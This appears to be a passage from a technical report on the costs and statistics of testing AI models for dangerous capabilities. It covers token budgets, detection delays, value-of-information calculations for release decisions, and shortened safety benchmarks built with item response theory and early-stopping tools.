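Even with a curve, the developer still has to choose a budget at which to decide whether the model crosses the threshold. There are reasonable arguments for a low budget. Most misuse probably comes from people with little money, and a low cap lets the developer repeat each task more often. It also makes strong models easier to tell apart. METR notes that AISI kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens in one analysis because, without it, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate their time horizons. That is a good reason for a cap when the aim is to compare models, but it doesn't make the result a realistic measure of danger.

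An attacker can also spend an entire budget on one target, which testers cannot do. At $10 a run, the developer's 500 trials cost $5,000. An attacker with the same budget could spend 500 times as much on a single target as the developer spent on each trial.

Raising the model's budget until its score levels off avoids having to guess how much an attacker could spend, but METR points out that this measure isn't well defined if the score never levels off. It may also exaggerate the danger, because a model that can carry out an attack only at a cost of $1 million adds little for someone who could hire a human expert for less.

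METR's note describes several measures that include price, but doesn't recommend one for every purpose. One measure is the cost of reaching a fixed score. Another is a human's cost to reach that score divided by the model's cost. If an expert charges $100 an hour for the 20 hours that The Last Ones takes, and a model's successes cost $80 each, the ratio is 25, and an attacker has a strong financial reason to use the model.

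Irregular proposes a related measure, the cost per success, which divides the cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. In the study with AISI, this cost was high at very small budgets and fell as the budget grew. It then rose again because some long runs continued after the model had made a fatal mistake. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for an attacker who only wants the cheapest successes, but it can be well below the budget that reveals the full danger. If tokens cost 20 cents per million and every run uses its whole budget, the model in the first example costs $8 per success at 2 million tokens and $33 at 50 million. An attacker who will accept any vulnerable target would choose the short runs, but one who wants a particular difficult target may need the long ones.

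Falling prices weaken the case for testing at today's typical budget. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 had dropped by 80% since its release, so the same money would buy five times as many tokens. Cottier's lower estimate is that the price of a fixed level of performance falls ninefold a year. At that rate, an attack that costs $1,000 at release would cost about $111 after one year and $12 after two, although some of that fall comes from the arrival of newer models. A developer that expects to keep a model in service for a year or two should therefore test with budgets that only a wealthy user would choose now. Nobody seems to have established how much larger those budgets should be.

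### Finding a large enough budget

AISI is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets, the smallest budgets at which a low score reflects what the model can do rather than a lack of tokens. It plans to find them by checking whether the set of tasks the model can solve has stopped growing as the budget increases.

McFadyen and colleagues define reach as the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs, which excludes most lucky successes. A developer could run its tasks with 5 million tokens, then 10 million, 20 million and 40 million, and stop when a doubling doesn't increase reach. It can save the unfinished runs and continue them at the next limit instead of starting again, and successful runs need no more tokens.

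The check depends on having enough exercises near the edge of the model's ability. If the next doubling would unlock 2% of all such exercises, a test with 71 of them has a 24% chance of including none of those it would unlock, and the tester would wrongly conclude that performance had plateaued. A single long task, such as The Last Ones, is even less reliable. Tests of it that stopped at 10 million and 20 million tokens would both have found no completions, so comparing them would have suggested that more tokens made no difference.

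Even a correct minimum budget applies only to the model, scaffold and type of task it was found for. It would also be expensive to find, because when a run keeps failing, each doubling of its budget costs about as much as everything spent on it before. A later section covers AISI's attempts to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs.

### Noticing a threshold late

When test budgets grow more slowly than capability, testers may notice that a model has crossed a danger threshold only months afterwards. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this delay. They place all dangers on one scale of severity and assume that a test never reports a danger the AI system doesn't have. The testers' estimate is the most severe danger they have detected. How well the tests cover each level is the test sensitivity,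 r. If the threshold is y* and the system's true level is y, then

detection power = 1 − exp(−total sensitivity between y* and y)

Suppose the threshold is at level 5 on a scale of 10. With a sensitivity of 0.5 per level, the tests have a 63% chance of detecting the crossing by the time the system reaches level 7. With a sensitivity of 2, the chance is 98%.

Tests for severe dangers are harder to design and run, so Bova and colleagues also consider what happens if the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. The weaker testing programme, which has a sensitivity of 0.5 up to level 6, then has a 41% chance of still having missed the crossing when the system reaches level 10, compared with 8% if its sensitivity had stayed at 0.5. Putting all the tests well above the threshold doesn't solve this, because the crossing then goes unnoticed until the system reaches the levels they cover. The numbers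 are illustrative, and real dangers don't fall neatly on a single scale.

*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) adds testing budgets and data from METR. Its simulation runs tests every three months from 2025 to 2030 and assumes METR's earlier trend, in which the time horizon doubles about every seven months. Bova estimates from the data that a task that takes a person twice as long costs about twice as much to run. A full test covers tasks ranging from those the current model solves 90% of the time to those it solves 10% of the time. When money is short, the simulated testers drop the hardest tasks first.

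Most of a test's budget goes to the hardest tasks, because they cost the most to run. If a full test covers tasks from 1 hour to 1,000 hours, with the same number of tasks in each doubling of length, tasks up to about 500 hours use half the budget and tasks up to about 100 hours use a tenth.

Bova then compares two ways of deciding whether the model has passed a time horizon of about two weeks. One fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve of success against task length and finds where it crosses 50%. The other adds up success rates, giving harder tasks more weight, to imitate the usual practice of setting a threshold on a benchmark score. With the logistic curve, detection rises sharply when the model crosses the threshold, even after large budget cuts. The weighted score works well only with close to a full budget. With smaller budgets, it detects the crossing late and becomes increasingly likely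 not to detect it by 2030.

This is good evidence that a score loses its meaning when testers remove the hardest tasks. It is weaker evidence that the logistic curve solves the problem, because Bova generated the simulated results from the same kind of curve. He also gave all models the same slope, although the slopes in METR's data varied a lot. Real models might do well on tasks of up to ten hours and fail on longer ones, or improve suddenly on long tasks, and extrapolating from short tasks would miss either pattern. The simulation also leaves out staff, time before release and weak elicitation.

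The delay also depends on how fast models improve. If time horizons double every seven months, costs rise in proportion to task length, and prices stay the same, a full test needs about 11 times the budget after two years. AISI found that time horizons on its cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the budget would have to grow 34-fold over the same period.

A low token budget adds a separate delay, which Bova's model doesn't include and a logistic curve wouldn't remove. AISI measured the 4.7-month doubling time with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. The frontier horizon was about 2 hours at that cap and about 14 hours at 50 million tokens. Going from 2 to 14 hours takes 2.8 doublings, so if the trend continued, a tester who kept the lower cap would first measure a 14-hour horizon about 13 months later.

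## The value of information and when to stop paying for it

More trials, more exercises and larger token budgets all make a test more informative, and all of them cost money. Whether the information is worth the money depends on the decision that follows. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, showed how to work this out before running a test. (*The Value of Information in War* credits the theory to the Stanford professor Ronald Howard in 1966, but Raiffa and Schlaifer had already defined its main measures.)

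As an invented example, suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards causes a loss of $100m. The safeguards cost $5m and prevent the loss. Without a test, releasing the model without safeguards costs $10m on average (10% of $100m), while adding them costs $5m whether or not the model is dangerous, so the developer should add them.

### What certainty would be worth

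A test that is never wrong would show nine times in ten that the model is safe, which would save the developer $5m. The other time, the developer would add the safeguards it would have added anyway, so it would gain nothing from the test. The perfect test is therefore worth 0.9 × $5m, or $4.5m, which Raiffa and Schlaifer call the expected value of perfect information. No test can be worth more than this to the developer in making this decision, so it can turn down a $5m test without knowing anything else about it.

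To value a real test, the developer goes through the possible results, finds the best choice after each one, and averages the losses. The expected value of sample information is then

value of the test = (expected loss of the best choice without the test) − (expected loss when choosing after the result)

Subtracting the cost of the test gives its expected net gain.

Suppose the false alarm rate is 10% and the detection power is s. If the developer adds safeguards after an alarm and releases the model without them after a clean result, its expected loss in millions of dollars is

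0.1 × (5s + 100(1 − s)) + 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 = 10.45 − 9.5s

The loss without a test was $5m, so a test with power s is worth 9.5s − 5.45 million dollars. It is worth $2.15m at 80% power and $3.58m at 95%. Even at 100% power it is worth only $4.05m, because false alarms still waste $0.45m on average.

### A test that cannot change the decision

When s is below about 0.57, the formula gives a negative value, but the test is worth zero because the developer can ignore the result and add the safeguards anyway.

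Safeguards that cost $5m are worth buying whenever the chance of a $100m loss is above 5%. A clean result from a test with 50% power lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to 5.8%, so the developer should still add the safeguards. An alarm raises the chance, so the developer should add them in that case too. With 60% power, a clean result lowers the chance to 4.7%, and the developer can release the model without them.

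The central result of value-of-information theory is that a test has no value for a decision it cannot change, however much it teaches the tester. The lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* add that free evidence is always worth waiting for if it might change the decision. Both points depend on the developer's willingness to act on what a test shows. If the developer has already promised customers a launch date and will release the model whatever the result, even a perfect test has no value for the release decision.

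### Where to stop

Suppose each trial has a 5% chance of revealing the danger if it is there. The detection formula then gives n trials a power of 1 − 0.95^n. Each trial costs $10,000, including staff time and delay, and the false alarm rate stays at 10% however many trials the developer runs.

| Trials | Detection power | Value of the test | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 56% | $0 | $0.16m | −$0.16m |
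| 18 | 60% | $0.28m | $0.18m | $0.10m |
| 32 | 81% | $2.21m | $0.32m | $1.89m |
| 59 | 95% | $3.59m | $0.59m | $3.00m |
| 76 | 98% | $3.86m | $0.76m | $3.10m |
| 150 | over 99.9% | $4.05m | $1.50m | $2.55m |

The first 16 trials together are worth nothing, so stopping there would waste the whole cost of the test. The 76th trial adds about $10,100 and the 77th about $9,600, which makes 76 the best place to stop. The net gain changes little around that point, and a developer that stopped at 59 would lose only about $0.1m.

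Finding the best number of trials can take a lot of calculation when the test is more complicated. Raiffa and Schlaifer offer a shortcut for ruling out large tests. Since perfect information is worth $4.5m, no test with more than 450 trials can pay for itself at $10,000 a trial. A test with 50 trials is worth $3.32m, which leaves at most $1.18m to gain from further testing, so the developer never needs to consider adding more than 118 trials to those 50.

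A developer can use the same method to set the threshold for reporting a problem. In the earlier example of a grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless trials, the developer had to choose how many flags out of 100 trials should count as an alarm. For any false alarm rate f, the value of a test in the release example is 9.5s − 4.5f − 5. A threshold of three flags gives the highest value, about $3.6m, compared with a little over $3m for two or four flags and $1.6m for one. Going from 100 trials to 200 and raising the threshold to six flags adds about $0.65m, so the extra trials are worth buying at up to about $6,500 each.

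After stopping at 76 trials, the developer may still have reason to spend money on improving the test. Suppose that the test can't detect one in ten dangerous models, however many trials are run, perhaps because the scaffold is too weak. With 76 trials, the detection power is then 88% instead of 98%, and the test is worth $0.93m less. Another 100 trials would cost $1m and recover only about $0.17m of value, all from models that the test can already detect. Better elicitation that made the other models detectable would be worth up to $0.93m.

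### Why returns can rise before they diminish

In the release example, the value of each additional trial rises from zero to a peak of about $199,000 at the 18th trial. Returns diminish only after that, with each later trial worth 5% less than the one before it.

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1984 that, in a broad class of decisions, the first small amount of information has no marginal value. If more information is ever worth something in these decisions, its marginal value must therefore rise over some range. Chade and Schlee (2001) restate and extend the theorem in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*.

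The theorem also covers decisions that can change gradually. Suppose the developer could choose any level of safeguards instead of all or nothing. Before testing, it picks the level with the lowest expected cost. Near its minimum, the cost curve is almost flat, so adjusting the level slightly saves very little. If a test result shifts the best level by 1%, adjusting to it saves only about a hundredth as much as adjusting to a 10% shift.

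The theorem has two main conditions, and either can fail in testing. One is that the best choice must not change abruptly when beliefs change slightly. If the chance of danger in the release example were exactly 5%, release and safeguards would both cost $5m on average, and the slightest evidence would be enough to choose between them. Any test whose detection power was higher than its false alarm rate would then have some value.

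The other condition is that information must not arrive too quickly. Suppose the chance of danger is 4%, low enough that the developer would release the model without a test, and there are no false alarms. The first trial has a 0.2% chance of revealing a danger. If it does, the developer spends $5m on safeguards to avoid a $100m loss, so the trial is worth 0.2% of $95m, or $190,000. Every later trial is worth less, so returns diminish from the start.

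The value of a test depends heavily on what the developer would do without it. If the developer would release the model, even a tiny test may be worth running, because one unmistakable failure can change that decision. If the developer would add safeguards, the test has to provide enough evidence of safety to justify dropping them, and a few trials without a failure can't provide that much.

Rising returns have odd effects on how much testing a developer should buy. Chade and Schlee list several effects that Radner and Stiglitz noted, including that nobody buys small amounts of information and that demand jumps when the price changes. In the release example, testing isn't worth buying if trials cost more than about $71,000 each. Just below that price, the best number of trials to buy is 38. A company with ten such models and enough money for 160 trials gains nothing by running 16 on each.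 If it runs 40 on each of four models and adds safeguards to the other six, the tests are worth $11.3m in total.

Economists disagree about how general this pattern is, partly because it depends on how they measure the amount of information. In several well-known models that measure it by the number of independent observations, returns diminish throughout. Chade and Schlee construct a case with the same measure in which returns rise forever. But they also cite a proof by Moscarini and Smith that returns must eventually diminish when there are finitely many choices and possible states of the world, which covers a developer choosing between release and safeguards.

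Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures the information in a test by how far its results are expected to move beliefs. If the tester always picks the most useful test that provides a given amount of information, the marginal value of information never rises, and even the first small amount is worth something. If the tester picks the least useful one, the first small amount is worthless for almost any starting belief.

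This suggests that a developer with a small budget should look for a test with a small chance of settling the question, rather than one that is certain to shift its beliefs slightly. Suppose a quick check can prove a model harmless by showing that it fails at something any attack would require. If 5% of safe models fail that clearly, and no dangerous ones do, the check is worth 0.9 × 5% × $5m, or $225,000, while the first 16 trials of the ordinary test cost $160,000 and are worth nothing.

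Returns can also rise more than once. *More Nonconcavities in Information Processing Functions* finds that the value of information can have a kink at each point where the best action changes. Suppose the developer could also choose lighter safeguards that cost $1.5m and prevent 80% of the loss, and that these are now the best choice without a test. With a 10% false alarm rate, the test is worth nothing until its power reaches 19%, when an alarm justifies paying for the full safeguards. Each further percentage point is worth $16,500 until power reaches about 85%. A clean result then justifies dropping even the lighter safeguards, and each point after that is worth $95,000. A developer that saw only small gains between 50% and 80% might stop improving the test just before the most valuable gains.

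### When one test is better for every decision

All these values depend on the particular decision, but one test can be at least as good as another for every decision. This is true exactly when someone could reproduce the second test's results by adding random noise to the results of the first. David Blackwell proved this for two possible states of the world, such as a model being dangerous or safe, in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), and more generally in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* adds another equivalent criterion, that the better test reduces expected uncertainty at least as much by every reasonable measure.

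With two states, the comparison between tests depends on their detection power and false alarm rates. The table gives the value of three tests in the release example, with safeguards costing $5m and then $20m. The chance of danger is still 10% and the loss $100m.

| Test | Detection power | False alarm rate | Value with $5m safeguards | Value with $20m safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 10% | $2.15m | $4.60m |
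| Noisy | 82% | 20% | $1.89m | $2.96m |
| Sensitive | 95% | 30% | $2.68m | $2.20m |

The noisy test has slightly more power than the strict one, but it isn't worth paying extra for, because the strict test is at least as good for every decision. If we randomly turn one in nine of the strict test's clean results into alarms, its false alarm rate rises to 20% and its detection power to 82.2%, which is slightly better than the noisy test.

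Neither the strict test nor the sensitive test is better in every case. The sensitive test is better when safeguards are cheap, because false alarms then cost little, but the strict one is better when safeguards cost $20m. Most pairs of tests with different designs are probably like this, so a cheap test that works as well as an expensive one for one developer may work badly for another.

If we ignore price, some tests are easier to compare. A test with 100 trials is at least as good as one with 50 of the same trials, because the tester can ignore half the results. Blackwell also showed that if one test is at least as good as another, n independent runs of it are at least as good as n independent runs of the other. So a tester who has shown that a new kind of trial is at least as good as the old kind doesn't need to check again for longer tests with equal numbers of independent trials.

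### Private and social value

So far the developer has borne the whole $100m loss. In practice, much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. Suppose the developer bears only 30% of the loss, or $30m, but would still pay the full cost of safeguards. Without a test, releasing the model without safeguards would then cost the developer $3m on average, which is less than the $5m for safeguards. A developer that considers only its own costs would release the model without them, although safeguards are still the better choice for society.

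To this developer, a test with detection power s is worth 2.5s − 0.45 million dollars, as long as that is positive. Raising the detection power from 80% to 95% is worth $0.38m to the developer and $1.43m to society. If the improvement costs $1m, the developer won't buy it, even though society would gain more than it costs. At $10,000 a trial, the developer stops at 50 trials instead of 76. The other 26 trials would cost $0.26m and be worth $0.54m to society.

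The same gap can make a weak test valuable. A test with 50% power is worthless to a developer that bears the whole loss, because that developer adds safeguards anyway. But a developer that bears only 30% of the loss would release the model without the test, and an alarm is enough to change that decision. The test therefore lowers the average cost to society from $10m to $5.7m. Requiring safeguards without any test would lower it further, to $5m.

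If the developer bears less than 5% of the loss, the safeguards cost it more than a disaster would, even if the disaster were certain to happen. It would then ignore even a perfect test, so paying for better testing would achieve nothing unless someone else, such as a regulator, could act on the result. In that case, the incentive or the rule needs fixing first.

The single-developer calculation also leaves out how others react. Other developers can learn from a published result without paying for it, which is another reason for private testing budgets to be too small. Competitors might also respond by racing or by copying a dangerous method. Chade and Schlee restrict their results to one decision-maker and expect extending them to several to be difficult.

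### Working with guesses

Nobody knows the chance of danger or the size of the loss, but a developer can check whether its guesses matter by changing them and repeating the calculation. The next table shows the results for a test with 95% power and a 10% false alarm rate, assuming that safeguards cost $5m and the developer bears the whole loss.

| Chance of danger | Loss of $20m | Loss of $100m | Loss of $1bn |
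|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0 | $0.41m | $3.96m |
| 5% | $0.24m | $4.04m | $1.79m |
| 10% | $0.98m | $3.58m | $0 |
| 30% | $2.93m | $1.73m | $0 |

The value of the test varies a lot. It is highest when the developer is nearly undecided between release and safeguards, so it does not simply rise with the danger. A zero in the top left means the developer should release the model without running the test, while the zeros on the right mean it should add safeguards without waiting for the test.

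Where testing is worthwhile, the best number of trials is less sensitive to the chance of danger and the size of the loss. With a 10% chance of danger and a $100m loss, it is best to stop after 76 trials. Halving the chance to 5% lowers that number to 62, while raising the loss to $1bn instead increases it to 122. Each trial adds 5% less detection power than the one before, so a much larger loss justifies only a moderate number of extra trials.

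The chance that a single trial reveals the danger matters more. If that chance is 0.5% instead of 5%, no number of trials is worth buying at $10,000 each, and the developer should simply add the safeguards. A pilot study of known failures, or of models deliberately made dangerous, could improve this estimate and would probably help more than a long argument about whether the loss is $100m or $200m.

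Raiffa and Schlaifer answer the broader objection by pointing out that the usual alternative also relies on guesses, but hides them. They complain that statisticians treat .05 and .95 with "superstitious awe" and pay little attention to consequences. A developer that always asks for 95% power has also judged how bad a missed danger would be, without writing that judgement down. Raiffa and Schlaifer's method also needs fewer numbers than it may seem to, because the developer only has to estimate how much worse each choice is than the best one would have been, not its total profit from the model.

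A developer that can't settle on one probability of danger can use a range, such as 2% to 20%. With safeguards, the expected loss is $5m across the whole range. If the developer instead acts on the result of the test with 95% power, the expected loss is at most $2.35m before the cost of the test. The developer can therefore justify a cheap test without settling on one probability.

### Catastrophic losses

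Release is harder to justify when the potential loss is very large. With a loss of $1bn and a 10% chance of danger, release makes sense only if a clean result lowers that chance to 0.5%, which takes a detection power of about 96%. A test of 62 trials or fewer is then worth nothing, because even a clean result would not justify release. As the assumed loss grows, the required power approaches 100%, and any blind spot in the test can make a clean result useless. If the loss is large enough, safeguards will always be the better choice in the calculation, so the decision effectively depends on the developer's guess about the worst case.

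That may be the right answer when safeguards are cheap and effective. If they are imperfect, though, a test could still help the developer choose between using safeguards and not releasing the model. If the potential harm is catastrophic, the developer should also consider that choice when estimating the test's value.

The calculation also treats a $1bn loss as exactly ten times as bad as a $100m loss. Raiffa and Schlaifer state this assumption explicitly, and it fails if the larger loss would bankrupt the company or if money can't make up for some harms. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes two alternatives for people who care about risk. One is the increase in expected utility, and the other is the most they should pay for the information. The paper advises against using the increase in expected utility to compare information across decisions when attitudes to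 risk matter. Either way, a developer that fears a catastrophe more than an equally likely series of smaller losses will demand more reassurance before release.

### Results that serve later decisions

A test may be useless for today's release but valuable later. Its results might help design safeguards, provide a baseline for the next model, or give a regulator evidence for a new rule. The value of a test for one decision is therefore only a lower bound on its total value. But almost any test might be useful for something, so a developer that relies on this argument should name the later decision and say which result would change it. A developer that can't predict those decisions can still use Blackwell's ordering to discard a test when another at the same price is at least as useful for every decision.

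In medicine, the value of a trial can be scaled by the number of patients its result will affect. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a clinic director choosing between an old drug and a new one, and multiply the difference in cure rates by the number of patients the choice will affect. A larger trial can therefore be worthwhile for a common disease when it would not be for a rare one. Similarly, a company that expects to use one evaluation method for its next five models could add up the value of improving it across all five releases.

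Health economists use the expected value of sample information to choose the size of clinical trials. The blog Healthcare Economist contrasts this with two common shortcuts: running as large a trial as the grant allows, and aiming for 80% power at the 5% significance level. In the release example, aiming for 80% power would mean stopping at 32 trials, with a net gain of $1.89m, compared with $3.10m at 76 trials. Spending a $1.5m budget in full would also be worse than stopping at 76. AI developers have far fewer past cases than health economists for estimating the chance of harm, so their figures will be rougher. But they can still check whether a planned test is large enough to change the decision before they pay for the first trial.

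## Shorter tests that give the same answer

Testers can save money by skipping trials whose results they could have predicted. A model that refuses the most tempting requests in a safety test will nearly always refuse the mild ones too, so including the mild ones adds little information. Testers can shorten a test by choosing more informative items, or by keeping the same items and stopping once the result is clear. Either method can save most of the cost of a test, but the shorter test often supports only a narrower conclusion.

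### Choosing the most informative items

Item response theory, which an earlier section used to measure correlations between items, can also help a tester choose them. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, use its two-parameter version. Each AI model has a safety level θ (the theory's usual word is ability), and each item has a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The probability of a safe answer is

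P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose safety level equals the item's difficulty (b) answers safely half the time. An item with higher discrimination (a) more sharply separates models just below that level from models just above it. The tester estimates a and b beforehand from the answers of many earlier models.

Fisher information measures how much one answer is expected to narrow down θ. It is the square of the rate at which P changes with θ, divided by the variance of the answer. The rate is a × P(1 − P) and the variance is P(1 − P), which leaves

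information = a²P(1 − P)

Information from independent items adds up, and the standard error of θ is roughly 1/√(total information). The table gives the information from three invented items for a model with θ = 1.

| Item | a | b | Chance of a safe answer | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp and well matched | 2 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Weak and easy | 0.5 | −2 | 82% | 0.037 |
| Sharp but much too easy | 2 | −2 | 99.8% | 0.010 |

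One item that discriminates sharply and is well matched to the model's ability gives as much information as about 27 weak, easy items. To bring the standard error down to 0.3, the tester needs 12 of the well-matched items or 298 of the weak ones. An item that discriminates just as sharply adds little information if the tester already knows how the model will answer it.

How well an item matches the model depends on θ, which the tester doesn't know at the start. An adaptive test therefore begins with a guess about θ, gives the model the item that is most informative at that value, and updates the estimate after the answer. It keeps choosing items and updating this way until the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out.

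Suppose every item has a = 2 and the tester starts with an estimate of θ = 0 and a standard error of 1. The model answers an item of difficulty 0 safely, which raises the estimate to 0.52 and cuts the standard error to 0.75. The most informative item now has a difficulty of about 0.5. The model answers that one unsafely, so the estimate falls to 0.16 and the standard error to 0.59. After about ten items, the standard error is around 0.3.

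Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, built an adaptive test that stops when its ability estimate reaches a chosen standard error, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. It allows for lucky guesses, and picks each item at random from the five most informative to avoid relying too heavily on one type. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it needed 41 of 5,600 items to estimate ability with an average error of 0.157, on a scale where most models fall between −3 and 3.

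The adaptive loop only works if someone has already run many models on every item. Suppose a new test has 1,000 agent tasks at $10 each. Running 70 models on all of them costs $700,000. If the adaptive version then needs 95% fewer tasks, it saves $9,500 per model and recovers the initial cost after 74 more models. Using public records avoids this cost. Spagliardi and colleagues, for example, took the models' answers for four of their six benchmarks from an existing leaderboard.

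### Results on six safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues repeatedly set aside ten models at random, estimated the item parameters from the other models, and tested the ten adaptively. They then compared the adaptive test's ranking of the ten with the full benchmark's ranking, using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The table shows how many items the adaptive test needed to reach a correlation of 0.90, and how well a random sample of the same number of items did.

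| Benchmark | Models | Items | Items needed for 0.90 | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 (314 categories of risk) | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team (hostile dialogues written by people) | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench (direct harmful requests) | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench (multiple-choice safety questions) | 29 | 11,435 | not reached at 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
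| SimpleSafetyTests (quick screening) | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP Bio (biology knowledge linked to weapons) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

On the five benchmarks where the adaptive test reached 0.90, it used at least 80% fewer items than the full benchmark, and 99.9% fewer on AIR-Bench.

Much of that saving doesn't depend on item response theory. A random 38 items from AIR-Bench gave a correlation of 0.93, so random sampling already cuts more than 99% of the benchmark, and the adaptive test saves at most another 32 items. Benchmarks can be shortened this much because their items are correlated with each other, which also limits the effective sample size of a long test.

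On SafetyBench, random sampling reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive test still fell short of that with 3,000. Setting aside ten models left only 19 for estimating each item's difficulty and discrimination, so the estimates were probably rough. But the adaptive test worked on WMDP Bio with equally few models, so rough estimates can't be the whole explanation. The adaptive test may also have chosen too narrow a range of items. With 68 items, it reached 0.70, while a fixed subset drawn equally from four bands of difficulty reached 0.84.

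Fixed subsets like this one are also easier to use, because every model gets the same items and a tester can run them all at once. The best purely information-based subset needed 99.8% fewer items on AIR-Bench, and 80% to 92% fewer on the other benchmarks where it had an advantage over random sampling.

### A ranking is not a failure rate

A short test can have a rank correlation above 0.90 with the full test and still put every model in the wrong place. If it ranks ten models but swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on, the correlation is 0.94. That may be good enough for a leaderboard, but it could be a problem for a developer that wants to know whether its new model is safer than its last one, if the two are next to each other in the ranking.

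Even a perfect ranking doesn't show whether a model is above or below a threshold. To estimate that, the tester can convert θ into an expected score on the full benchmark by using the formula to calculate P for each item and averaging the results. Li and colleagues did this for five capability benchmarks and found that the reconstructed scores closely matched the real ones. For the held-out models, Spagliardi and colleagues compared only rankings, so their results don't show how accurate the conversion would be for safety. For rare failures, its accuracy would depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, because six items are too few to measure a rate of one in a thousand.

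The safety level helps separate models with nearly perfect scores. Of the 77 models, 67 answered more than 95% of the Anthropic Red Team prompts safely. One model answered 95.7% safely and another 99.9%. These scores look similar, but the first model failed 43 times as often, and the two models' estimated safety levels differed by almost five units.

### The items that a short test leaves out

Before choosing their fixed subsets, Spagliardi and colleagues drop every item on which past models' answers have a variance of 0.01 or less. With this many models, a single dissenting answer raises the variance above 0.01, so the rule removes only the items on which all past models agreed. Li and colleagues go further and drop items that more than 95% of models answer correctly. An adaptive test leaves out most such items anyway, because P is close to 1 and the information is close to zero, as with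 the last item in the first table.

Choosing test items by their Fisher information is sensible if the aim is to rank models that resemble the earlier ones. For safety testing, it removes the items on which a failure would be most surprising. Fisher information is an average over possible answers, weighted by their predicted probability, so an answer predicted to be almost impossible adds very little to an item's score. If every past model refused a request for help with a nerve agent, the short test would omit that request, and the developer wouldn't find out from it that a new model complies.

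Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts, and every past model refused the same 300. After a change in training, a new model complies with 15 of those 300. One pass through the full benchmark would reveal all 15 failures, assuming the model always complies with them. A short test drawn from the other 700 prompts would reveal none, however many times the tester repeated it. Adding 50 of the 300 at random would give a 94% chance of catching at least one failure. Each prompt takes only a single question and answer, so the 50 are worth the small amount of extra testing.

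Six prompts also can't cover 314 categories of risk. A model that becomes less safe in only one category would probably get the same result on the adaptive test as before. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait. A model can refuse direct requests and still be easy to manipulate through text hidden in a document, and a single θ averages over such differences.

### Stopping once the estimate is precise

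AISI points out that new or safety-critical tests may have no bank of items with known difficulty. Its open-source tool optstop doesn't need one. It runs the items of the planned test in random order and checks along the way whether to stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the tool's two rules for stopping.

The precision rule stops a test once the credible interval is narrow enough. This interval is the range that contains the model's true score with a chosen probability (97% by default), given the results so far. In the main experiments, it had to be less than 5 percentage points wide. The stabilisation rule is a fallback for scores that would take too long to reach that width. It fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths and stops the test when they have almost stopped shrinking. The tool applies both rules to repeats of a single item and to whole groups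 of items, such as one model's results on one benchmark. If neither rule stops the test, it runs to its planned end.

Pilditch tried the tool in nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten trials per item, or roughly 2,000 planned trials. Three settings used pass-or-fail questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, with success rates of about 5%, 50% and 83%. The other six used a writing test, scored either in whole points from 0 to 10 or on a continuous scale, and varied how much the model could write. He ran every test to the end, recorded where the tool would have stopped, and compared the score at that point with the final score.

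The tool would have saved 81% of the trials on average, with a range of 57% to 97%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score changed by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most. The savings were largest for tests with continuous scores, because each score carries more information than a pass or a fail. Among the pass-or-fail tests, the tool stopped after 318 trials when the success rate was about 5% and after 815 when it was about 50%, where results vary most.

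Some of this saving comes from the original plan, which repeated each item ten times. That is a lot for questions that a model tends to answer the same way each time, and Pilditch expects smaller savings on tests with fewer repeats. He also found that, for pass-or-fail and continuous scores, fixed random samples of the same size came about as close to the full score as the tool did. The tool's main contribution is therefore deciding when to stop, which is useful because a tester can't know in advance whether a test will need 318 trials or 815.

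The credible intervals can also be too narrow. In a simulation of pass-or-fail tests with true rates between 10% and 90%, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. A tester who needs the stated precision might therefore set a stricter target than the decision requires.

### Why rare successes need a safeguard

In the setting with the largest reduction in trials, optstop stopped after 54 of 2,000. Stopping that early did no harm to a writing score, but it could make a dangerous-capability test miss rare behavior. If a model does something dangerous once in 100 trials, 54 independent trials have a 58% chance (0.99^54) of missing it. The trials also covered only 54 of the 200 items, so they could not reveal a failure that only the other 146 would trigger.

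As a safeguard for this case, the tool multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target whenever the estimated success rate is below 1%, so a 5-point target becomes a 1-point target. In a simplified calculation, where the tester starts by treating all success rates as equally likely and sees no successes, the 97% interval falls below 5 points after 68 trials. That many trials would miss a 1-in-100 event half the time. The interval falls below 1 point after 348 trials, which would miss the same event only 3% of the time but would still miss a 1-in-1,000 event 71% of the time.

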